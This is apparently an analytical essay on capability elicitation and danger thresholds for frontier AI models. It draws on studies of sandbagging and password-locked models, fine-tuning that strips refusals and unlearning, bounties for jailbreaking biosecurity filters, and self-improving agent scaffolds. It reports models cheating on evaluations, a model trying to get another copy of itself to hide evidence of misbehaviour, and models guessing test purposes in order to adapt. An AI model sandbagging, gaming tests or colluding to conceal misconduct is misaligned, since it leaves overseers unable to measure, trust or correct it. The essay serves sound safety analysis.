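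Evaluators also tend to have little time. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic asked seven of its technical staff to spend more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. None thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's job. One estimated that it roughly doubled productivity and said the work was now mainly managing several agents at once. Two hours is enough to tell whether a model is obviously ready to replace a colleague, but leaves little time to find the best way of working with it. Someone who has stolen the weights can spend months on that.

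### Models that hold back

Human-bounding elicitation assumes that the model is trying. Evaluators can remove many ordinary reasons for poor performance by using a helpful-only model. If a model is generally reluctant to do harmful tasks, for example, training it on a few of them will probably remove that reluctance everywhere. Clymer worries that sandbagging could be much more selective, with a model cooperating on nearly everything and doing badly only on the few tests that decide whether people will trust it.

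If a model holds back on only a few tasks, its pattern of strengths and weaknesses may look odd, and if it holds back on many, training is more likely to remove the habit by accident. Clymer argues that general research ability would be hard to hide, because a company has many engineers trying to make its models better at research, and they would notice if they failed. He argues that it would be easier to hide a skill for which nobody has expectations, such as the ability to fool a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity to detect harmful behaviour. A low score would not look suspicious because nobody knows how good a given model should be at this.

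The developer's evaluators may therefore judge the lower edge of the usable band more reliably than the upper edge. Developers are under strong and constant commercial pressure to draw out useful research. They put much less effort into drawing out the abilities that would make a model dangerous despite monitoring, and a scheming model would have most reason to hide those abilities.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can recover a skill that a model is hiding. They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough to restore it fully. Training on one hidden skill could also unlock others, even those with a different password.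 When the researchers could grade the model's answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) still often worked.

Taylor, Black and colleagues made the exercise more adversarial in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify the sandbaggers. However, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious problem for detecting dishonest models, but it matters less for setting a danger threshold, because the higher score shows how capable the model can become whether or not it was sandbagging.

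Both results are encouraging, but they depend on a correct demonstration or a reliable grader. Evaluators can supply these for an exam question, but nobody can write a demonstration of alignment research better than any human has produced, and a grader may not recognise when the model is performing below its ability on such research.

Human demonstrations can also teach a model working habits that don't suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks in machine learning, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts. A model trained to copy the experts might check less often and do worse as a result.

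Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but if a model never tries the approach that would reveal its ability, the training has nothing to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Clymer thinks evaluators can often deal with it by telling the model which approach to try and checking that it does. This works as long as the evaluators can think of the approach themselves.

The choice of training tasks also matters. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, with collusion with another model among the test tasks. If the model holds back only on collusion, training on the other five tasks may not correct this, and its poor score on collusion would look like a real limit. Experiments with artificial sandbaggers don't resolve this problem, because researchers built those models to underperform and knew how well each could do. A model that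 had learned to sandbag during ordinary training might do it by some other mechanism, and nobody would know how well it could really perform.

Current models seem to try to outguess their evaluators, though not always well. Forkast describes a sandbagging test of GPT-5.6 Sol by Apollo, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. The model tried to work out what the test was for and adapt to it. In about 70% of the samples where it did this, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, so its strategy did not work. This is only mildly reassuring, because the protection came from the model's poor guesses and not from the strength of the elicitation.

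### Models that cheat

A model can also make a test unreliable by cheating to raise its score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR's main measure uses over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day. METR works out the task length, in human working time, at which the model's chance of success drops to 50%, and calls this the model's time horizon.

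When METR ran these tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test, or breaks a task's rules, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol got hold of hidden code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

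| How METR scored cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None; beyond the test's reliable range |

Based on the same recorded behaviour, the model would have fallen below a danger threshold of 50 hours under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

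Evaluators most want to know whether the model could have solved the task honestly, and none of the rules can establish that. Scoring cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do so, which means 11.3 hours may be too low. Scoring it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, two careful teams could get different rates of cheating, and therefore different scores, from the same model.

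The test was becoming too easy even for models that cheat less. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described it as nearly saturated, meaning that few of its tasks were still hard enough to separate the best models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Even with unlimited time and a perfectly cooperative model, evaluators could not have narrowed that range much without harder tasks.

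METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which both suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This judgement was reasonable but no longer an upper bound of the kind Clymer describes. METR also took some comfort in how openly the model misbehaved, since a company that notices this much cheating would probably notice something worse. It said it could worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

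### The company as its own examiner

When the reference actor is an internal team, the company usually decides for itself whether its tests were hard enough and whether the model passed. Even honest evaluators can get this wrong, because their colleagues want to release the model and borderline evidence can support either conclusion.

Anthropic published a report in February 2026 that argued, among other things, that its models posed little risk through automated AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that part in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. A survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also cited its earlier research, which found that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

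In its next report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was not false, but it placed Anthropic on the favorable side of its own threshold, which used the number two.

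Outside evaluators reduce this problem but do not remove it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

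Anthropic had similar powers over METR's later study of its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment and that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

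### Researchers who use the model every day

A developer's researchers, who use a model every day for months, may elicit much more capability from it than its evaluators do. They may also get access to it before the public does. METR's study of Anthropic tracked when each model became available to most employees, including models the company never released.

By late 2025, Anthropic was relying on its researchers' impressions because its tests had become too easy. *wunan's shortform* reproduces a thread about Claude Opus 4.5 by METR's Hjalmar Wijk. Wijk noted that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, and that the model's heaviest users reported a median twofold increase in their output and a mean increase of more than threefold. He suspected these figures were inflated, but thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

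That suspicion is reasonable. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, while the median reported increase in speed was threefold. People can do tasks faster without producing proportionally more value, especially if they now do tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated their gains.

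METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, provides the best evidence on the cumulative effect of daily AI use. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

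Part of the evidence was Anthropic's adaptation of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or that its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

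Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. Adding recent unreleased internal models made a single jump harder to believe and raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more.

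If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by considerably more. Cotra explains why. In Anthropic's example, where computing power and algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of

$$\frac{81}{3} = 27 = 3^3,$$

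which is three normal years of improvement in one. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the normal rate, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that the rate of discovery $R$ depends on research labour $L$ and the computing power for experiments $K$ like this:

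$$R \propto \sqrt{L \times K}.$$

With $K$ unchanged, doubling $R$ requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up of the researchers' work after several months at the faster pace. Anthropic's employees, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, put it at about twelvefold on average. The two figures are close, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's estimate would change considerably if experiments mattered more or less than labour.

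The evidence about Anthropic's pace does not show how much more its researchers can get out of a model than its evaluators can. Measuring that would require giving both groups the same model and the same research tasks. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. The researchers probably do get more, since they have much more time, but a model that speeds up thousands of small jobs might still score the same on a difficult research test whoever ran it.

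Daily use makes a model more useful and also exposes behaviour that short tests miss. While monitoring its own employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found incidents that it shared with METR. In one, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. For risks from misaligned models, METR now considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than testing one model when it goes on sale. In its first such assessment, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company that still wanted its evaluators to be the reference actor could at least have them test a model throughout its internal use and copy whatever its researchers had found to work best.

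### A direct contest with outsiders

Companies can check whether their testers are good stand-ins for attackers by having them compete with outsiders, as Anthropic did with its bug bounty, which pays the public for jailbreaks. Anthropic wanted its internal testers to outperform the hundreds of participants because it might eventually face attackers more sophisticated than any a bounty could simulate.

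Anthropic compared its automated testing system with bounties held between April 20 and September 11, 2026, on the filters that block help with biological weapons. The comparison covered eight questions that the filters should have blocked and three generations of filters, for a total of 24 combinations. Anthropic reports that the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

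This is close to what Clymer's comparison requires. If the bounty participants are at least as good as the attackers Anthropic expects, and the automated system is better than the participants, then the system should be a good bounding adversary for those attackers. The argument depends on the assumption about the participants, who came for the prize money and may not resemble a well-funded weapons program. Anthropic itself also judged the contest and has not yet published a detailed account.

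The contest tested how well Anthropic can get past its own filters, not how much research ability its evaluators can draw out of a model. A similar contest for research ability would be easy to design. The evaluators would record their best score on a research test before release, and the company would offer a prize to any outsider or employee who beat it with the same model in the following months. The Princeton group would have lost such a contest badly, because its best score for Claude Opus 4.5 on reproducing scientific papers was 42% and Carlini raised it to 78%. A company that ran these contests regularly would learn how far its evaluators usually fall short, and could lower its danger threshold by at least that much.

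## Outside attackers with stolen weights or fine-tuning access

Carlini nearly doubled the Princeton group's score with only an ordinary customer's access. An outsider who could also retrain the model, or who had a copy of its weights, would have many more ways to improve its performance.

How much more an outside attacker can get out of a model depends on their access to it, their skill with AI systems, their computing power and their time. An attacker may have some of these without the others. A graduate student may know how to fine-tune a model but lack the hardware to run it, and an intelligence agency may have enough chips but no copy of the model. A danger threshold that specifies only "an outside attacker" is therefore incomplete, because a change in any of the four could change what the attacker gets out of the same model.

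### What each level of access permits

| Access | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Write prompts, build scaffolds, pay for more running time and collect the answers | Filter and log requests, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning service | All of that, and train the model on chosen examples | All of that, and inspect the training examples and test the retrained model |
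| Full weights | Train the model by any method, alter its internal activity, run it unobserved and pass on copies | Nothing to the stolen copy |

With ordinary use, an outsider can change what the model reads and the software around it, but not the model itself. They can still transfer some of its ability to another model through distillation, which means training that model on the stronger one's answers. The stronger model's developer can close the outsider's accounts, but the outsider keeps the answers already collected. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, attackers closed about 40%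 of the gap in hazardous-chemistry ability between an open model and an unrestricted leading one without having the leading model's weights.

A fine-tuning service lets customers change the model itself. The customer sends training examples, and the developer trains a private version on its own computers and keeps the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which training on as few as 10 examples got GPT-3.5 to ignore its restrictions. But the customer can use only the training methods the service offers, and the developer can reject suspicious examples, filter the retrained model's output and shut that model down.

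Someone with the full weights has none of these limits. They can train the model for as long as they can pay for chips, and change its internal activity while it runs. They also do not have to defeat the filters that a developer places around a hosted model, because those filters do not come with the weights. Removing the refusals trained into the model is also becoming easier and cheaper, according to *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces standard tests for how well models withstand such changes.

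Che and colleagues measured how much difference access to the weights makes. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with eight "unlearning" methods meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved versions at several stages and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's weights or internal activity.

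The original model had answered 70% of the test questions correctly. The best model from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The most successful prompt attack on each model raised the scores to between 27% and 39%, but the most successful tampering attack brought seven of the eight back to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but its unlearning method had impaired its ability to write fluently. Fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps, each a single adjustment of the weights.

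On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. AISI also contributed a prompt attack that most of the research team could not see, as a stand-in for methods nobody has published yet. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Tampering results also improved predictions of the worst that a prompt attack could do. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 with tampering attacks added.

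Evaluators who test as if they had stolen the weights will therefore usually get a cautious estimate of what customers could do with prompts. Testing with prompts alone does not give a cautious estimate of what someone with the weights could do, because a few minutes of training may recover knowledge that no prompt elicits. However, Che and colleagues tested only versions of one small model, using a multiple-choice exam on knowledge the model had once had. They found that such knowledge returns easily, but they did not test whether an outsider could train a leading model to do research it had never been able to do.

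### Why theft is permanent

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the access that a thief would gain by stealing them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose weights OpenAI published that August, warns that determined attackers could fine-tune them for harm and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Before publishing weights, a developer can test what people might do with them. Theft has the same consequences as publication, but the developer doesn't choose when it happens and may have tested only what its customers could do with the model. After a theft, the reference actor can suddenly be someone much more capable than those customers.

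The thief has no deadline either. They can keep working on the model for years, using any elicitation technique published in that time. Suppose someone had stolen a leading model in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. With enough skill and chips, the thief could later have added at least some of the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimates for such training. Even excellent tests of the original model could have underestimated what it could later do, because the technique did not yet exist.

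A thief can also sell the weights or post them online. The relevant skill and computing power are then those of the most capable person or group with a copy.

A stolen model gives the thief less of an advantage as time passes, which helps the developer. *TamperBench* puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the closed ones, so a thief who needs a year to bring out a model's abilities may find that a free one has caught up, though the stolen model would be no less dangerous. Theft is therefore most valuable to someone who can use the model at once, which favours people who already have chips and experienced staff.

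### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had its own researchers fine-tune the model as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They note that companies had often tested open models by checking how reliably the released version refused harmful requests, although an attacker can train the refusals away.

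Wallace and colleagues defined their adversary unusually clearly, as a person or group that has the weights, understands machine learning, has good reinforcement-learning software and can collect training material on the dangerous subject. The adversary can spend seven figures in dollars on computing power but could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Wallace and colleagues represented this adversary using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which is probably better than most attackers could build.

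The budget was large for a model of this size. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, a type of processor widely used for AI. If an hour on one chip costs $2, then $1 million buys 500,000 hours, or

$$\frac{500{,}000}{2{,}100{,}000} \approx 24\%$$

of the original training. For a model that took a hundred times as much computing power to train, the same money would buy only about a quarter of one percent. That could still be useful, since many of the fine-tuning gains that Davidson and colleagues reviewed cost less than 1% of the original training. But an adversary who is generously funded for attacking gpt-oss may be a modest one for attacking a leading model.

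The definition sets no limit on the adversary's time, but the experiment had one, because OpenAI wanted to release the model.

The researchers first rewarded the model for answering requests it had been trained to refuse. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a general science exam. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it on expert material and had it practice searching the web while it worked. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text.

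Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of two kinds of model. DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were the leading open models, which anyone could already download. OpenAI's o3 was a stronger model that customers could use but not download. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent the most that a customer could get by evading its restrictions. The study therefore compared full access to a weaker model's weights with clever prompting of a stronger model.

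| Test | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge, multiple choice | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Above the experts' approximate score of 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below a strong expert's 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
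| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below a strong expert's 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | No human score | Three points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | No human score | Both scored zero | Not compared |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, even after fine-tuning, and OpenAI published the weights.

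In most of these tests, the stronger model with a customer's access outperformed the weaker model with a thief's access. Full access to the weights helps a great deal with a given model, but it may not make up for starting with a weaker one.

### What the extra training added

The biology scores rose substantially, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the end of refusals and to web browsing. On the long-answer test, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned version beat the experts. The model's weakest skill was finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it did not reach the expert level even with training aimed at that skill.

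In cybersecurity, the training added very little. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. The model didn't try to browse the web in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general problems: the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, and more practice at hacking did not fix these problems.

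The researchers also tried training the model on successful attempts by a stronger one, and having it choose among several possible next moves. None of these techniques added more than four percentage points. In biology, asking many copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer did not help.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve for the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts:

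$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt. If every attempt were independent, $\alpha$ would equal 1, but it is lower when the model tends to fail the same way each time, so further attempts add less. The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts while privately searching publicly available code for flaws. An attacker trying to stay hidden in someone else's network probably could not, because each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice.

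These results make it less likely that anyone could have turned gpt-oss into something far more dangerous with a few million dollars and the methods of mid-2025, but they don't give a firm upper bound. The training sets were small and missed some skills, and the scaffolds were basic. Wallace and colleagues cite research in which more elaborate scaffolds, with agents that track progress and delegate work, performed better. Wallace and colleagues also did not try to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though a comparison with a similar model trained on more biology suggested that this would not have been an easy way to make the model more capable.

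The comparison with open models has a different weakness. The researchers did not fine-tune DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. The comparison therefore overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that publishing it would add little. But that argument works only for a model that isn't far ahead of the open ones. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. The theft of a leading research model could add a large risk all at once.

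The starting model also matters more than the study might suggest. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged every model they had evaluated to be meaningfully below the High level for cybersecurity. By December, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach that level, partly because they could work alone for longer. Four extra percentage points did not change the verdict on gpt-oss, but they could for a model just below the threshold.

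### The missing test of AI research

Wallace and colleagues left AI self-improvement out of the study. They write that the model was not close to the High level and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer, because OpenAI had already trained it on many software and research problems. OpenAI ran its self-improvement tests on the released model and on the version without refusals, but it did not train a version to be as good as possible at AI research.

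This was a sensible way to use limited time in August 2025. The cybersecurity results give the second reason some support, since the extra training failed to remove general weaknesses in planning and tool use that would also hold back a research agent. But the expectation about research remained untested, and the first reason no longer applies to the best models, now that Anthropic has met its own danger threshold for AI research. The gpt-oss study doesn't show how much a thief could add to a leading model's research ability.

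A modern version would need a different design. Hacking challenges and biology questions are easy to train on because they have known answers. A thief could also train a model on well-specified research tasks, such as making a training program run faster, because a computer can measure the result. Choosing a good research question is much harder to reward automatically. Fine-tuning might therefore improve a stolen model's engineering without improving its scientific judgment, and a single score for "research ability" would hide the difference.

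### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to criticise the method before it finished the work. METR read an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and records of an earlier trial on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. It made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI adopted nine of the 17. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth.

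Several of the changes improved the elicitation or made it easier to judge. OpenAI added training material on errors in laboratory procedures after METR pointed out that this skill might decide whether a model counted as High. It also separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by inability, and described its assumed adversary more clearly. It declined another recommendation from reviewers to use a stronger scaffold in all tests, because it expected little further gain.

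The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that the decision was holistic, based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers therefore know much about whose effort the test assumed, but not what score would have stopped the release.

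The margin in biology may have been narrow. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was below o3, but METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all but the one on errors in laboratory procedures. The fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and only someone who knows where OpenAI set the threshold can tell whether crossing it would have taken a little more elicitation or a lot.

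METR's review was also deliberately narrow. OpenAI would consider only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The scope excluded attackers with more resources than the assumed adversary. METR gives the example of a biology company that retrains the model extensively for ordinary purposes and publishes the new weights, which others then develop further. No single person needs to have both bad intentions and a large budget. Someone with published or stolen weights can build on other people's work, but the study assumed an adversary who had to do everything alone.

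### What a thief could do with a research-capable model

A stolen model that can do AI research can do the work of many researchers only if the thief has enough chips to run many copies at once.

A single copy may be fairly cheap to run. The weights of gpt-oss-120b fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A leading model is probably much larger and might need one or more whole servers, but a small group could plausibly rent those. A workforce is a different matter. Suppose a thief wanted 1,000 copies working around the clock for a year, each reading and writing 50 tokens a second. There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year, so the total would be

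$$1{,}000 \times 50 \times 31{,}500{,}000 \approx 1.6 \text{ trillion tokens}.$$

That is over 30,000 times the 50 million tokens that one model could use on each of AISI's four-hour hacking exercises. One copy working at the same speed could use 50 million tokens in about 12 days.

Research also needs chips for experiments. Cotra's simple model of research, in which the rate of discovery $R$ is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times K}$, makes it possible to estimate how much this would slow a small group. Suppose that AI does all the research labour $L$, and that a thief with $C$ chips uses a share $s$ of them to run the model and the rest for experiments, $K$. Then

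$$R \propto \sqrt{sC \times (1-s)C} = C\sqrt{s(1-s)}.$$

The best choice is to use half of the chips for labour and half for experiments, which makes the rate of discovery proportional to $C$. A group with a hundredth of a developer's chips would make discoveries at a hundredth of the rate the developer could reach with the same model. The same ratio holds even if labour and experiments are not equally important, as long as doubling both doubles the rate. If doubling both less than doubled the rate, as might happen when researchers duplicate each other's work, the small group would be less far behind.

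A rival AI developer or a wealthy state therefore has far more to gain from the research ability of a stolen model. It may already have the chips, people who know how to train models, and private research to build on. It could replace a weaker model in its existing systems with the stolen one within the few months when the theft gives it the greatest advantage. The distillation campaigns that eSecurity Planet describes suggest that some developers already want their competitors' capabilities badly enough to extract them at scale, even without the weights.

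The limit on small groups will weaken as chips improve and developers find cheaper ways to run models. A budget that supports ten copies of a stolen model today may support many more in a few years. By then the model will probably be well behind the leading models, so a small group is unlikely to win a research race with it, but the group could eventually afford a good deal of research directed at something harmful.

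Many harms need much less computing power than a research programme. Someone planning a biological attack might want answers to a few hundred difficult questions, which one copy of a model could provide quickly. The attacker's main limits would be laboratory skills, equipment and materials. A break-in takes longer, but it doesn't require thousands of copies working for a year. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test. DW reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that Hugging Face said an autonomous system of AI agents drove the attack from beginning to end. A thief with comparable models could choose the targets and use the models without OpenAI monitoring them.

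Research-capable models are likely to be good at cyberattacks too, because both AI research and cyberattacks involve long stretches of programming, testing ideas and recovering from mistakes. When the feared harm is faster AI research, the computing power required is a good reason to assume the attacker is a state or a rival developer. That doesn't justify dismissing small groups when the same model could also help them with cyberattacks or weapons.

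A research-capable model could also make up for a small group's lack of skill. The adversary in the gpt-oss study had to understand machine learning and know how to run reinforcement learning. A model that can do a substantial share of AI research can do much of that work, including writing the training code, building scaffolds and diagnosing failed runs. After removing the model's refusals, the group could ask it to help improve its own performance. They would still have to pay for the chips and decide what they wanted, but might no longer need a team of experts.

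## A deployed agent that builds its own tools and uses spare compute

A research-capable model could help a thief improve it, and it could do much of the same work on itself while doing its ordinary job. A research agent can't be useful without most of the means of elicitation. It must run code, because most AI research involves writing and testing programs. Its experiments may take hours or days, so it must keep running for that long. It needs chips and often training software to study other models. A company that wants a lot of research done will also run many copies at once.

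Most other jobs give an agent far fewer tools and much less compute than research does. An agent that answers customers' questions may have a fixed set of tools and a few minutes for each conversation, so it has no chance to rewrite its scaffold or train a model, even if it knows how. A research agent might do both because someone asked it to. The developer can't prevent this by taking away the tools and compute, because the agent needs them to do the research.

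An agent in this position can raise its own capability by writing a better scaffold, using more computing power on each problem, sharing results with other copies of itself, or training another model.

### Writing a better scaffold

To improve its scaffold, an agent must be able to edit the code that runs it and tell whether a change helped. A theoretical design called the Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial, but nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test.

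Their system started with one simple programming agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, it picked an existing agent, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. That agent read the records of its own test runs, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its own code. The system tested the new version and kept it as long as it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Over 80 rounds, with the underlying model unchanged, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

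The researchers used two programming tests. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot sets exercises in several programming languages. They also tried the finished scaffolds with other models, and tried each scaffold on the test it had not practised on:

| Test | Model | Test used to develop the scaffold | Original scaffold | Revised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
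| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original scaffold, but it was almost ten points ahead with the revised one. A developer who had tested both models only in the original scaffold would have seen no sign that the newer one was more capable.

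Part of the measured gain came from selecting the best agent after the scores were known. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14% to 38%, but the best agent reached only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The Polyglot experiment also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the changes to the agent and o3-mini to solve the tasks, so only the SWE-bench experiment shows a model improving its own results.

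Self-improvement seemed to matter there. In a comparison run, the original agent wrote every revision rather than letting improved agents write their successors. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In another run, each agent could build only on the latest version, and one bad change made later progress harder.

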